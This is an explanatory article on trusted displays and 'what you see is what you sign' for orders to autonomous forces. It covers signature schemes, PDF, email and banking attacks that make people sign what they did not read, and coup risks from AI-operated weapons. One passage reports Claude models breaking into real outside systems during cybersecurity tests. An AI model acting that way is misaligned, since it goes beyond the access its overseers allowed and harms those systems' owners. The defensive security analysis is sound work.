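# What You See Is What You Sign: Trusted Displays for Approving Military Orders

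## Digital signatures and the signer's view

A digital signature is a string of data that ties an electronic document to the holder of a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if the document has changed since signing. Banks, tax offices and software companies use digital signatures to show who approved what, and many legal systems treat them much like handwritten signatures.

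A person signing on paper reads and signs the same sheet, but a digital signature covers bytes, while the signer reads a screen that software has drawn from those bytes, or possibly from others. The requirement that the screen match the signed bytes is called "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS). A trusted display is meant to meet this requirement by showing what is about to be signed on a screen that software on the signer's ordinary computer cannot alter. Engineers first worried about this problem for contracts and payments. A mismatch would matter much more if a signature could move weapons, and some writers on AI now propose arrangements in which it would.

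### One message, signed and checked

Take a short order to a guard post: HOLD GATE 3.

Signing begins with a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a number of fixed size. A toy hash function might count A as 1, B as 2 and so on, count digits as themselves, add everything up, and keep the remainder after dividing by 33. In the order HOLD GATE 3, HOLD adds up to 39 and GATE to 33, so with the 3 the total is 75. Dividing 75 by 33 leaves a remainder of 9, which is the order's hash.

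The signer has a key pair. The private key stays secret and the public key goes to everyone. In a toy version of RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, the private key can be the exponent 7 and the public key the exponent 3, both for arithmetic with remainders after division by 33. To sign, the signer raises the hash to the power 7:

9⁷ mod 33 = 15

The signature is 15, and it travels with the order. The receiver works out the hash of the order as it arrived, which is 9, and separately raises the signature to the public exponent:

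15³ mod 33 = 9

The two results match, so the signature is valid. They match because raising a number to the 7th power and then to the 3rd returns the original number.

Suppose someone alters the order in transit, changing the 3 to an 8. HOLD GATE 8 has the hash 14, but the signature still gives 9, so verification fails.

The toy scheme has two weaknesses that real schemes have to avoid. Anyone can factor 33 into 3 and 11 and use those factors to work out the private exponent. The hash is a worse weakness, because GATE adds up to exactly 33, so the orders HOLD 3 and HOLD GATE 3 have the same hash and the same signature would be valid for both. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, a design for robots that act only on signed missions, state the two properties a real scheme needs. It must be infeasible to find two different inputs with the same hash. An attacker who has obtained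 signatures on any messages of their choice must also be unable to produce a valid signature on a new one.

A valid signature establishes that somebody used this private key on exactly these bytes, but not what that person thought the bytes meant. More cryptography cannot close this gap. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls it the "intent gap": the signature proves that a key delegated authority, not that a human intended the particular action that followed.

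On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and said that the newer post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute, are unaffected. Even a perfect signature scheme would not solve the display problem, because an attacker who can get the rightful signer to sign the wrong bytes does not need to forge a signature.

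### Keys in hardware, and more than one signer

A private key stored in a file is easy to copy. Malware on a laptop could copy the key once, and the attacker could then sign anything, from anywhere, for years. Manufacturers therefore moved keys into signing devices such as smart cards, USB tokens and, later, cryptocurrency hardware wallets. These devices keep the key in a chip that never releases it. The host, which is the ordinary computer or phone that prepares the data, typically sends the device a hash, and the device returns a signature after its owner enters a PIN or presses a button.

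This stops an attacker from carrying the key away, but an attacker who controls the host can still request signatures while the card is in the reader. A typical smart card has no screen, and nobody can recover a text from its hash. In the toy example, the card receives 9 and returns 15, or receives 14 and returns 20, and nothing on the card shows which number belongs to the order its owner wanted. An officer who reads HOLD GATE 3 on the laptop and types the PIN may therefore be signing an order for gate 8.

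Threshold approval requires signatures from at least k of n named people for an action. The checking software can count k separate valid signatures, or each person can hold a share of a single key, so that any k shares together produce one signature. *HDP* (2026) is a protocol for recording which human authorised an AI agent. Its first version makes multiple approvers act one after another. The planned next version would use threshold signatures so that approvers don't have to wait for each other.

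The gain is easy to estimate. Say a thief has a 5% chance of obtaining any one person's key, independently of the others. With a single signer the thief succeeds 5% of the time. Under a two-of-three rule the thief needs at least two keys, and the chance falls to

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

The rule also keeps working when one signer is ill or out of contact, which a three-of-three rule would not. But it protects against a false order only if the signers check the order independently. If one compromised system feeds all three screens, it can deceive all three signers at once, as happened to the signers at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025. Honest signers with secure keys can then fully approve an order that none of them has read.

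### From the document to the verifier

The gap between text and bytes can open at several points, some of which need no attacker at all.

What an officer reads and what the officer signs can differ before anything reaches a screen. The officer states an order in a sentence, and software turns it into a structured record with a unit, a place, a start and an end. The officer signs that record, and the executor acts on it. The executor is the force, machine or software that checks the signature and carries out the order. In Chepuri and Srivastava's design, the natural-language request is kept as an explanation for humans, while the robot acts on the structured encoding. That seems the right choice, since a machine needs one unambiguous reading. But someone who reads the sentence and signs the record may have approved something other than what they read. Chepuri and Srivastava point out that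 an unforgeable signature doesn't help if the software that compiles the mission picked the wrong object.

Next comes the host. Malware there can keep one record for the screen and pass the hash of another to the signing device.

The renderer is the software and hardware that turn data into the text or images a person sees. It can mislead a signer even on a host free of malware, because the same bytes can produce different pages. Office procedures assume that two people who open the same file will read the same thing. Kain, Smith and Asokan (2002), in *Digital Signatures and Electronic Documents*, built files that violate this assumption. In one Word document, a conditional field checked the date, so that a line of testimony read "I did not have" in the first half of the month and "I did have" from the 16th on. The file contained both wordings from the start and its bytes never changed, so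 a signature check could not detect the change on the page. A spreadsheet cell could show different text depending on the reader's operating system. With links to a remote file, the forger could even choose the new wording after the victim had signed.

Several of these tricks were clumsy. The linked versions modified the open document and prompted the reader to save it, and attacks through macros needed lax security settings. The programs are also more than twenty years old. But the tricks exploited a more general weakness, which is that the signature covers O and no human reads O. One scenario that Kain and colleagues describe applies to orders almost unchanged. Alice submits an expense form that shows small sums to Bob, who approves it, and large sums to Cathy, who pays. An order could similarly show gate 3 to the approver (the official who reads the display and signs) and gate 8 to the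 executor.

Even if the correct text reaches the display, the approver may miss part of it. Some of the text may be below the edge of the screen, the software may have shortened a long identifier to its first and last few characters, or the approver may skim.

The button has a different defect, which is that pressing it doesn't identify the record being approved. A PIN or fingerprint has the same defect. A compromised host can swap the record after the approver reads it but before they press the button. On devices that allow it, the host can also queue a second request behind the first so that one PIN entry approves both. The signing device then signs whatever hash it has received.

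The executor's software must interpret the signed bytes as well as verify them. If its map numbers the gates differently from the signer's, a valid order sends the guards to the wrong place. Chepuri and Srivastava require a canonical encoding, so that one mission always yields the same bytes, and they include the format version in those bytes. A fixed tag prevents a signature on another kind of record from being accepted as a mission. One-time numbers and expiry times stop an attacker from reusing an old order. None of these precautions establishes which physical gate "gate 3" refers to, because the signature does not cover the link between a name in the order and the thing it names.

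A trusted display secures the step between drafting and execution, when the signer reads and approves the order. It isolates the renderer and the approval button from software on the host, and ties both to the device that holds the signing key. It does not change the drafting software or the executor's map.

### Signed orders for armed forces

The case for requiring several people to approve military orders comes mostly from work on coups. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), written for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that soldiers are a safeguard because anyone who wants to seize power by force must persuade enough of them to go along. Fully autonomous forces could remove that need. The whole army would not have to be automated, since coups have succeeded with very few troops. Sixty were enough to depose the president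 of Dahomey in 1967.

One proposed remedy keeps the ordinary hierarchy and gives each junior officer a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general can command a large force only through human subordinates. Another lets large groups of weapons act together but requires several people to approve their orders, with more approvers for larger changes of objective and perhaps a court that can veto unlawful orders. A later article, Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026), still lists multi-party authorisation among the rules that need thinking through, along with geofencing and a cap on how much autonomous force one person may command.

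Neither piece specifies how a weapon would check that the right people had approved. Digital signatures are the obvious candidate, because a machine can verify one without judging a voice, a face or a uniform. Chepuri and Srivastava's main example, a hospital robot, shows how this could work on a small scale. An operator sees and signs a structured mission to take one package from the pharmacy desk to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30, through the public corridor, with no video recording. A language model plans the route, but separate software must compare each action it proposes with the signed mission and refuse any that falls outside it. *HDP*, by contrast, records what a human authorised and leaves enforcement to other systems.

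*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a full design for defence. It starts from Australian policy, which requires an identifiable accountable officer for each function that uses AI. Rules of engagement, targeting directives and the mission plan become clauses in a machine-readable legal instrument, which is cryptographically bound to the system it governs. A checking layer applies the clauses before the system acts. It can block an engagement that falls outside them or refer it to an identified commander with a specification of the proposed act, and it logs any approval against a named officer. The machine's credential is stored in hardware so that nobody can transfer it to a captured or foreign device.

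The clauses are loaded before launch and set the area, the period and the classes of target, and authority lapses beyond those limits. If the system then loses its link, the approval before launch may be the last human decision for hours. A lieutenant can call back to question a strange order, but software that checks only signatures and limits will accept any order that satisfies both, even if the display showed the signer a different one.

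These proposals come from outsiders. No military appears to have published its own scheme in which AI-operated forces act only on orders signed by named officials, though a classified one may exist. The institutions that would have to decide on such a scheme are now taking shape. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

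## What the principle requires

Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen coined the phrase "what you see is what you sign" in 1998, according to *What is WYSIWYS?* by Cryptomathic, a cryptography company. Landrock had founded the company, and Pedersen was its chief technology officer. The company's short definition requires that the text on the signer's screen be demonstrably authentic and that the signer be unable to sign a tampered document.

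The concern predates the name "What You See Is What You Sign". Briscoe (1996), an engineer at BT, warned a mailing list on digital signatures that a web page could download its fonts from elsewhere, so signing the page alone would not protect the shapes of its letters. Briscoe proposed signing every file the page links to, and every file those files link to in turn. Peter Lipp of Graz University of Technology replied that the signing application should know which files belong in the list. Briscoe granted that a programmer might in principle know every way of linking one file to another, but would not have felt secure relying on that.

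### A definition in terms of meaning

In 2005, Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, called the slogan "intrinsically wrong", because signers never see the bits, only one of their possible presentations. The slogan also mentions only the signer, although a legal dispute may turn on what the recipient saw. They proposed this requirement instead:

F_S(doc) ≡ F_V(doc)

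In this equation, doc is the document's bytes. F_S is the whole chain of transformations that the signer's software and screen use to turn those bytes into something a person can read. F_V is the same chain for a verifier, meaning anyone who later checks the signature and reads the document. ≡ means "has the same meaning as". The equation must hold for every verifier, at any time after signing, on any computer and with any application or settings.

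Lioy and colleagues use a fax as their example. If a firm faxes an order for 40 chairs, F_S might give a crisp page and F_V a grey, streaky one. The two images differ almost everywhere, but the buyer and seller both read 40 chairs, so the order stands. If a streak crosses the number so that it could be 40 or 46, the equation fails because the received page is now ambiguous. Lioy and colleagues considered requiring identical pages but rejected the idea as stricter than necessary and very hard to achieve across so many different systems.

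This tolerance requires somebody to decide when two pages mean the same thing. *SealClub* (2022), a system for checking a paper document against its digital original, treats a change smaller than a punctuation mark as noise. Punctuation can matter a great deal, since "No fire" and "No, fire" differ by only a comma. Identical pages can also mean different things to different readers. The date 03/04 is 3 April to a British officer and 4 March to an American one, and comparing the two screens would not reveal the problem.

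A single failed comparison can refute the requirement, but testing cannot confirm it, because people will later install viewers that were not tested. Lioy and colleagues therefore wanted to model F_S and F_V as mathematical functions and work out which properties would guarantee the equation. Their short paper proposes this work but does not carry it out. In practice, engineers get closest to a guarantee by choosing formats so simple that correct renderers can differ very little in what they display.

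### Three conditions

The equation leaves two things out. It takes for granted that the signing device signed the same doc that the screen displayed, which Lioy and colleagues state as a separate requirement. It also compares one person's view with another's, so a clause that nobody can see passes the test. WYSIWYS in full therefore needs three conditions:

- Same bytes: the renderer and the signing device receive the same string.
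- Same meaning: all parties' renderers give that string the same meaning.
- Nothing hidden: the signer's renderer shows everything in the string that could affect a reader or the executor.

The compromised host that displays HOLD GATE 3 but has the card sign HOLD GATE 8 violates only the "same bytes" requirement, because each order is plain text that looks the same on every screen and has no hidden content.

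A service's design can leave the same opening without any malware. Estonians who sign through a website with their national ID card sign a bare hash that the service provider supplies. The thesis *WYSIWYS Extensions to the Estonian ID Card Browser Signing Architecture* calls this "blind signing". A card reader with its own small screen may not help either. One manufacturer advertised its reader for a Dutch bank as a "sign-what-you-see" device, but *Designed to Fail* (2012) traced a fundamental flaw to how its designers had divided the work between reader and PC.

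*Dynamic content attacks on digital signatures* (Alsaid and Mitchell, 2005) suggests using one application for both reading and signing, which makes it harder to swap the document between the two steps. Malware that controls the application can still make the swap.

The computer scientist Audun Jøsang and his colleagues tried a second device instead. Jøsang and AlFayyadh named the goal in the title of *Robust WYSIWYS* (2008), and *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) describes a scheme for banking. The customer enters a transfer on a computer, and the bank sends the details it received to the customer's phone. The phone then photographs the computer's screen, converts the photo to text and compares that text with the bank's details. If malware displayed one account number and sent another, the two won't match. An attacker would have to control both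 the computer and the phone.

Twelve people made a total of 60 attempts at the photo step with an iPhone 3GS, and 49 attempts gave usable text. Newer cameras would surely do better. Document layout is a more lasting limit. A bank transfer has only a few short fields, but Alzomai and colleagues note that documents with a more elaborate layout would need a standard format before software could convert a photo back into bytes without ambiguity.

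Fonts provide the clearest example of how "same meaning" can fail. A document stores each character as a number, and a font supplies the shape. If the recipient's computer lacks the signer's font, it substitutes another. If the substitute draws the code for 3 in the shape of an 8, the signer reads gate 3 and the recipient reads gate 8, even though both have the same bytes and can see every character. Alsaid and Mitchell credit Jøsang and colleagues with showing in 2002 that font substitution can change a document's meaning from one computer to another. *RE: Unicode and Security*, a mailing-list message by Fynn (2002), describes a hypothetical font that displays any number after a dollar sign as a tenth of its real value.

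The signer and the recipient can also see different text by accident. FSFLA (2024), a Latin American free-software group, discussed a corner case in PDF fonts where most viewers show the text normally but some printers shrink it to a thousandth of the intended size. A recipient who prints the file on one of these printers misses text that the signer saw on screen.

Many attacks break two conditions at once. The Word document whose testimony changed on the 16th of the month gave different readers different meanings, and it also contained a sentence that the signer had not seen. Kain and colleagues attribute such tricks to "hidden parameters" such as the time, the viewer's machine, the viewer's actions or a remote file, which can change the page even when the signed file stays the same. In one of their scenarios, a student submits homework that loads its text from a remote file, and an automatic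 system timestamps and signs the submission. The student can then keep writing until the teacher opens it, and can even copy the sample solutions if the teacher has posted them by then.

*Re: What's Up Johnny?* (Müller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack on a commander-in-chief who signs every email. An enemy sends the commander a friendly message that also contains the sentence "I hereby declare war", with formatting rules that hide it on small screens. The commander answers from a phone. The email program quotes the original message below the reply, as most do, and signs the whole text. The enemy then forwards the signed reply to the armed forces, where the same rules display the declaration of war on desktop screens and hide the small talk.

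The signature is valid, and the commander's own device made it. Müller and colleagues tested email programs that support OpenPGP and S/MIME, the two main standards for secure email. They found that 17 of 19 programs supporting OpenPGP and 21 of 22 supporting S/MIME were vulnerable to at least one of their attacks. Those counts cover attacks that leak encrypted mail as well as attacks on signatures. The team reported the flaws to the vendors.

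The "nothing hidden" requirement can also fail on its own. In the discussion that Fynn joined, John Hudson had described a font that shows invisible characters in place of a clause requiring the licensee to pay $10,000 for every use of the lowercase letter e. If the document embeds this font, all parties see the same harmless page. The bytes match and the equation of Lioy and colleagues holds, but the signature covers a clause that no one has read.

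Such a clause becomes dangerous once a program processes the document, because the program reads the stored characters and ignores the font. Similarly, a person might approve text that only a language model reads. One fix is to count the executor's software as another verifier, with its own F_V. That seems right for orders, since the executor's reading determines what the force does.

"Everything" in the third condition has to mean every part of the file that can change what a reader understands or what the executor does. A file also contains lengths, compression tables and other details that no signer needs to read, so somebody has to specify the format completely enough to tell the two apart.

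### Signed PDFs that change

People commonly sign contracts and invoices as PDFs, and Adobe's cloud service alone handled 8 billion electronic and digital signature transactions in 2019. A PDF consists of numbered objects, such as pages, fonts and images, and an index that lists where each object is and whether it is in use. Software can edit the file by appending new objects and a new index, leaving the old bytes unchanged. This lets a second party sign a contract without invalidating the first signature, which covers only the bytes that existed when the first party signed.

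In 2019, researchers showed that malformed additions could change what a signed PDF displayed. Vendors responded by checking for malformed additions and for objects on blocklists. Mainka, Mladenov and Rohlmann (2021) then got past these defences in *Shadow Attacks*, using additions that followed the PDF standard.

Their attacker helps prepare the document, as an employee might draft a contract for a manager, and plants content that the viewer does not show. The manager reads a harmless page and signs it. The attacker then appends data that changes only what is visible. This data may remove an image that was covering other text, or change how a form field displays. In the most thorough variant, the file contains a second set of content from the start, and the new index switches to it. The signature remains valid in each case.

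Of the 29 PDF applications that Mainka and colleagues tested, 16, including Adobe Acrobat and Foxit Reader, were fully vulnerable to at least one kind of attack. Another 10 gave the same warning for an attack as for a legitimate second signature, so users could not tell the two apart from the warning. Vendors had fixed 15 of these 26 applications by December 2020. Adobe's fix compares the document with and without anything added after signing. LibreOffice tells the user whenever a later addition leaves part of the file unsigned.

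The attack violates the "nothing hidden" requirement when the manager signs. It also violates "same bytes" when the recipient opens the file. Lioy and colleagues had asked that the recipient's viewer and signature checker receive the same string, but the screen shows unsigned bytes along with the signed ones.

The 2019 researchers had recommended a warning for any content outside the signature's scope, which would have enforced that rule. Vendors chose a different defence because the standard permits legitimate additions. Mainka and colleagues concluded that a viewer could be secure only by departing from the standard. A format for orders could avoid this conflict by forbidding additions. Each approver would sign the same fixed bytes, and the system would keep the signatures in separate files.

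### Cures and their costs

The simplest solution is to sign only plain text, which has no macros, conditional fields or hidden pages. Alsaid and Mitchell object that this may limit signing to one file type, since most document formats permit some dynamic content. How plain text appears also depends on conventions outside the file. For instance, byte 164 stands for a generic currency sign in one older Western European character set and for the euro in its successor. The signer and executor would have to agree on the character set and font in advance, which is a small burden for an order as short as HOLD GATE 3.

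Restricted formats keep some layout but ban content that can change or disappear. Kain and colleagues report that Austria's signature rules admitted only formats with an available specification and without "dynamic changes" or "invisibilities". These two bans correspond closely to the second and third conditions. Kain and colleagues had found so many surprising features that they would have hesitated to certify any format as free of dynamic content. They also doubted that office workers would accept such a format.

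Improving the signing software without changing the document format gave mixed results in tests. One product that added a signing button to Word and Excel stopped none of the attacks on those formats. Another blocked changing fields but still permitted macros. Adobe's "invisible" signatures resisted the attacks well.

In *What You See Is What You Sign*, Scheibelhofer chose XML, a text format that labels each piece of data. His design adds signed schemas, which define what a document may contain, and signed stylesheets, which define how it looks. Signing the stylesheet follows the same reasoning as Briscoe's advice about fonts. The drawback is that some documents need their active parts. Alsaid and Mitchell point out that a spreadsheet converted to XML without its macros may be useless.

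A fixed list of fields is stricter still. In *CA-less Mutual Co-Signing of Documents over a Unidirectional Visual Channel* (2026), a scheme for two people to sign the same document, software encodes the content fields, adds the format version, hashes the result and signs the hash with an identifier. A proof then limits an attacker's chance of passing off fields that the signer never signed:

P(undetected change) ≤ P(forged signature) + P(hash collision)

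This works only if different lists of fields never have the same encoding. Suppose a format joins the gate number and the squad number with nothing between them. Gate 12 with squad 3 and gate 1 with squad 23 would both become 123, so one signature would be valid for both orders. A separator between the fields prevents this.

The proof covers only the bytes, not what appears on the screen, so the renderer must still show every field. An engineer can check that it does if the list of fields is short and fixed. But a fixed list can't express every order. "Hold gate 3, but let ambulances through" needs either a field for exceptions or a box for free text, and free text brings back the problem of interpretation.

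The remaining solution is to sign an image of the document. Alsaid and Mitchell describe a commercial program that works like a printer. It turns the document into an image file, shows the image to the signer and then signs it. *Self-Contained Digitally Signed Documents* (Soderstrom, 2014) also treats the document to be signed as a well-defined visual impression. Converting the document to an image removes macros and conditional fields, and every verifier receives the same pixels.

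Images are large, though, and attackers can exploit their file formats. An A4 page at 300 dots per inch has about 8.7 million pixels, or 1.1 megabytes in black and white before compression, while the text HOLD GATE 3 takes 11 bytes. *Hiding Malicious Content in PDF Documents* (2012) warns that an attacker can use the structure of text and image formats to obtain a signature on a document that differs from what the signer approved.

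Alsaid and Mitchell proposed that the program that created a document also produce a static version for signing, but they found a related weakness in this approach. An attacker could rename a Word file as plain text, so that the software would find nothing to remove, then restore the old name after signing. They recommend that the signature also cover the file name.

When a machine executes an order, the main problem with a picture is that the machine must convert it back into text and may misread it. The system could send a structured record with the picture, but then someone must say which of the two counts, and for a machine it would have to be the record. A short list of fields, shown in full, therefore suits such orders better than an image.

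### Blind signatures, non-repudiation and comprehension

A blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum introduced in the early 1980s, deliberately hides the content from the signer. A bank can sign a digital coin without learning its serial number, so it cannot later trace who spent the coin.

The toy RSA keys from the guard-post example show how this works. To get a signature on 9, the customer multiplies 9 by 2³, which gives 72, and sends the bank 6, the remainder after division by 33. The bank returns 6⁷ mod 33 = 30. The customer divides this by 2 and gets 15, the valid signature on 9, although the bank saw only the 6. The bank limits its risk by using this key only for coins of one value. Blind signing, by contrast, happens because the signing device cannot show the data, which the signer would like to read.

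Non-repudiation means that signers cannot credibly deny their signatures later. Vendors sometimes confuse it with WYSIWYS. Cryptomathic's *eIDAS*, a page about European signature rules, says the purpose of WYSIWYS is to ensure that nobody can alter a signed message, and adds "non-repudiation" in brackets as if it meant the same thing. *What You See is What Gets Signed* is more careful. It says that its architecture, which protects both the signer's view and the keys, "helps to assure non-repudiation".

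An accurate display and a signature that is hard to disown can each exist without the other. An officer who saw gate 3 on the display but unknowingly signed for gate 8 may still find the signature hard to disown. Two officers who share one key can each claim that the other signed, even if the display was perfect.

A signature also doesn't show what the signer meant by it. The signer may have been approving a document, witnessing it or logging in, and Codecraft Papers, a collection of essays on software, advises readers not to assume which. Kain and colleagues describe adding a field to the signed data to state the signer's intention, such as "Alice approves". The fixed tag in Chepuri and Srivastava's signed missions serves a similar purpose.

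The three conditions do not require the commander to understand the order, although understanding affects whether an approval is a real decision. For example, a commander who knows no Finnish can sign an order written in Finnish on a flawless display, and all three conditions will hold.

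## What makes a display trustworthy

A compromised host can draw anything on its own screen, including a perfect copy of a security prompt. Password prompts had this problem long before digital signatures were common. A program on a shared terminal could imitate the login screen, record the next user's password, report a typing error and then start the real login screen. The user would assume they had mistyped the password and enter it again.

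### The trusted path

One remedy is a trusted path, a channel between the user and a computer's security mechanisms that other software cannot imitate or alter. The US Defense Department required one in its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, a scheme for grading computer security. The criteria first appeared in August 1983, and the department adopted a slightly revised version as a standard in December 1985, according to the US government's National Computer Security Center.

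The criteria define a "trusted computing base" as all the hardware, firmware and software that enforce the security rules. A trusted path connects a person at a terminal directly to this base, and only the person or the base can open it. On Windows, Ctrl+Alt+Delete can open such a path because Windows never passes that key combination to ordinary programs. A user who presses it gets the real login screen even if a fake one was showing.

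Grade B1 did not require a computer to have a trusted path, but B2 required one for logging in. B3 required one whenever users had to be sure they were reaching the trusted base, for instance to change their security level, and the path had to be "unmistakably distinguishable" from any other. B3 also required the trusted base to be small enough for evaluators to analyse and test.

An intelligence analyst with several windows open could easily type secret text into an unclassified one, so in the 1980s the Defense Intelligence Agency specified the Compartmented Mode Workstation, which labelled each window with its classification. Nextgov's *Compartmented Mode Workstations still in demand for secure applications* (1996) calls its security "B1-plus", meaning grade B1 with extras such as secure windows and a trusted path. The agency had abandoned the design by then, but manufacturers were still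 selling the workstations to the Defense Department.

In Trusted Solaris, an operating system of this type, and its successor, Solaris Trusted Extensions, a coloured stripe above each window's title bar shows the label, according to Oracle. Another stripe occupies a reserved strip of the screen, and Oracle's *Solaris Trusted Extensions User's Guide* states that no window can cover or move it. A symbol appears there when the user is dealing with the trusted base. The strip must be reserved because a program that could draw on the whole screen could draw its own stripe and symbol. Oracle's *Trusted Solaris User's Guide* tells users to call the administrator at once if the stripe is missing. It adds that a stripe still visible on a locked screen may also indicate a problem, presumably because a fake lock screen might leave it there.

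These labels show the analyst how secret a window is, but they don't guarantee that its contents are correct. A compromised program in a correctly labelled SECRET window can still display gate 3 and send gate 8 to the signing device. The trusted base was also large, because it had to include the window system and much of the operating system.

### Five requirements

A trusted display applies the same idea on a smaller scale by moving the trusted path into separate hardware. Its designer assumes that an attacker already controls the host. That assumption became more reasonable in 2026, when Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).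 If software can break into networked machines with nobody directing each step, an approval should not depend on any such machine being uncompromised.

A device that meets the following five requirements can show an order correctly even when the host is compromised:

- Own screen and button: the host can neither draw on the screen nor simulate a press.
- Direct control: the component that holds the key also drives the screen, and it computes the hash itself from the data it displays.
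- Small renderer: the code that turns data into text is short enough for people outside the manufacturer to check completely.
- Proof of origin: the user and the executor can tell a genuine device from an imitation.
- Press after display: the device signs only after it has shown the complete data and its owner has then pressed the button.

The device loses direct control of its display if the host sends it screen text and a separate hash to sign, because malware can then make the two disagree. The device therefore has to receive the whole order and parse it well enough to display every field. This is practical for a short, fixed list of fields, which a small renderer can draw in one built-in font without scripts or links.

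The last requirement is that the device follow a fixed order. It receives the data, displays it, waits for a press and signs exactly what it displayed. If new data arrives while the device is waiting, it must discard the earlier request and start again, which prevents a swap just before the press.

### Smart cards and card readers

A bare smart card meets almost none of these requirements, as European standards bodies accepted early on. CEN/ISSS's *Protection Profile — Secure Signature-Creation Device Type3* (2001), a security specification for signature hardware, requires a correct display before signing but allows it to be provided outside the device. The application that shows the document may also compute the hash and send only that to the card. The specification treats this application as part of the card's surroundings and excludes it from the evaluation. A card could therefore pass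 a demanding evaluation that did not cover the screen its owner reads.

Adding a screen and keypad helps, but it isn't sufficient. The Dutch bank ABN AMRO gave customers the e.dentifier2, a card reader with a small display, a numeric keypad, and OK and Cancel buttons. *Designed to Fail* found a fundamental flaw in this reader. When it was connected by USB, the OK button did not control the signature. An infected PC could give the reader the go-ahead without waiting for the customer to press OK, so malware could choose a payment and complete it alone.

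Researchers later found the same flaw automatically. Radboud University's *ABN AMRO e.dentifier2* describes how a Lego robot operated the reader while software inferred a Mealy machine, a map of the device's internal states and its response to each input in each state. The flaw appeared in the map of the original reader but not in the map of an updated version. This is a good argument for simple devices, because a robot can work through the behaviour of a machine with a dozen or so keys but not that of a laptop.

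British banks used a different reader that was not connected to the PC. The customer typed numbers into it and copied out a one-time code to log in or approve a payment. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson reverse engineered the system, and Schneier reprints their summary in *More European Chip and Pin Insecurity*. The weaknesses included reusing authentication tokens and "overloading data semantics", which means letting one piece of data stand for different things. A reader for orders would need to avoid such overloading, because an officer who sees only the number 3 can't know whether it refers to a gate, a squad or an hour.

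### Totals that hid a substitution

The German chipTAN comfort system came closer to a trusted display. Savings banks were introducing it in 2009 and gave customers a reader the size of a pocket calculator with its own screen and keypad. The customer enters a payment on the PC, and the bank's web page shows five bars that flicker between black and white. Light sensors on the back of the reader read the payment details from the flicker. The reader displays the amount and the recipient's account number, and the customer confirms each. The reader then computes a TAN, a one-time code valid only for this payment, which the customer types into the PC.

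RedTeam Pentesting's *Man-in-the-Middle-Angriffe auf das chipTAN comfort-Verfahren im Online-Banking* (2009) tested the system assuming that malware controlled all traffic between the PC and the bank. The security firm never had to tamper with the reader. Its most serious finding was that for batch payments, in which a customer approves several transfers with one TAN, the reader displayed only the total amount and the number of transfers.

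Suppose a customer sends €900 to a landlord, €80 to a power company and €120 to a dentist. The malware replaces all three account numbers with the attacker's and leaves the amounts alone. The reader correctly displays €1,100 and 3 transfers before and after the swap, so even a careful customer cannot notice it.

Let R(d) be what the renderer displays for the data d. The screen can reveal that someone has replaced d with d′ only if

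R(d) ≠ R(d′)

For a batch, R kept two figures and dropped the account numbers, so a huge number of batches produced the same display. For orders, R must produce different displays whenever two orders would make the executor act differently. A screen showing "3 units, 2 areas" would fail this test because it would look the same whichever units and areas the order named.

RedTeam Pentesting then extended the attack to single payments. While the customer entered one transfer, the malware opened a batch in the background that contained one transfer of the same amount to the attacker. Because this was a batch, the reader showed the amount and the number of transfers (1) instead of an account number. The malware also changed the instructions on the web page to list exactly those two figures for the customer to check. A customer who remembered that the reader should show an account number might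 still have noticed.

International payments had a third weakness. An IBAN, the international form of an account number, can have up to 34 characters, but the reader displayed only the third, the fourth and the last four. Malware could substitute another IBAN and change the instructions on the web page, so that the customer compared these six characters with whichever positions in the intended IBAN held the same ones. RedTeam Pentesting considered a match very likely. For a German IBAN, which has 20 digits after the country code, the chance is about 53% if the digits are random and the page can list the positions in any order. It rises to about 96% if the attacker can choose among ten accounts.

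None of the attacks could change the amount unnoticed, so RedTeam Pentesting still preferred chipTAN to the older system of numbered code lists, which let malware change the amount as well. The firm thought training could help customers spot the attacks on single and international payments. Customers could spot the batch attack only if the display showed more detail, and the firm recommended showing as much of each transaction as possible.

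By 2012 criminals had found a simpler approach. Malware called Tatanga looked for the account from which it could steal the most, started a transfer and told the customer that the bank was running a chipTAN "test". *Man-in-the-Middle Bank Fraud Attack* (Schneier, 2012) quotes a description of the fake instructions, which ask the customer to generate a TAN and enter it. The chipTAN reader worked as designed, but the host had given the customer a false explanation of what the reader's screen meant.

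This suggests an addition to the five requirements. The device itself should display what kind of action it is about to approve, and users should learn what to check from training or from the device, never from the host. A reader that displayed "BATCH OF 1: RECIPIENT NOT SHOWN" would have made RedTeam Pentesting's second attack much harder, though people might not read such a warning.

### ZTIC and Android Protected Confirmation

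IBM's Zurich laboratory designed the Zone Trusted Information Channel (ZTIC), a USB device that displays what the bank has received. It is about the size of a memory stick, with a small screen and buttons for OK and Cancel. According to its developers, Baentsch, Buhler and colleagues, the customer banks in an ordinary browser while all traffic passes through the ZTIC. The device makes its own encrypted connection to the bank using TLS, the protocol that protects most websites. When it recognises a money transfer, it holds the message back, displays the important details, and continues only after the customer presses OK.

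Malware on the PC can change a payment before it reaches the ZTIC, but the changed payment will appear on the ZTIC's screen. The malware cannot change the payment after that, because the PC then carries only encrypted data. Baentsch and colleagues describe the device as a window to the server. The bank doesn't need to change its software, which makes the device easier to introduce.

The drawback of that convenience is that the ZTIC has to find the transfer inside ordinary web traffic, and it passes along anything it does not class as sensitive without displaying it. If the bank redesigned its payment page, or an attacker found an unusual way to submit one, the device might not recognise the transfer. A signing device for orders could be stricter and refuse any data it cannot fully interpret.

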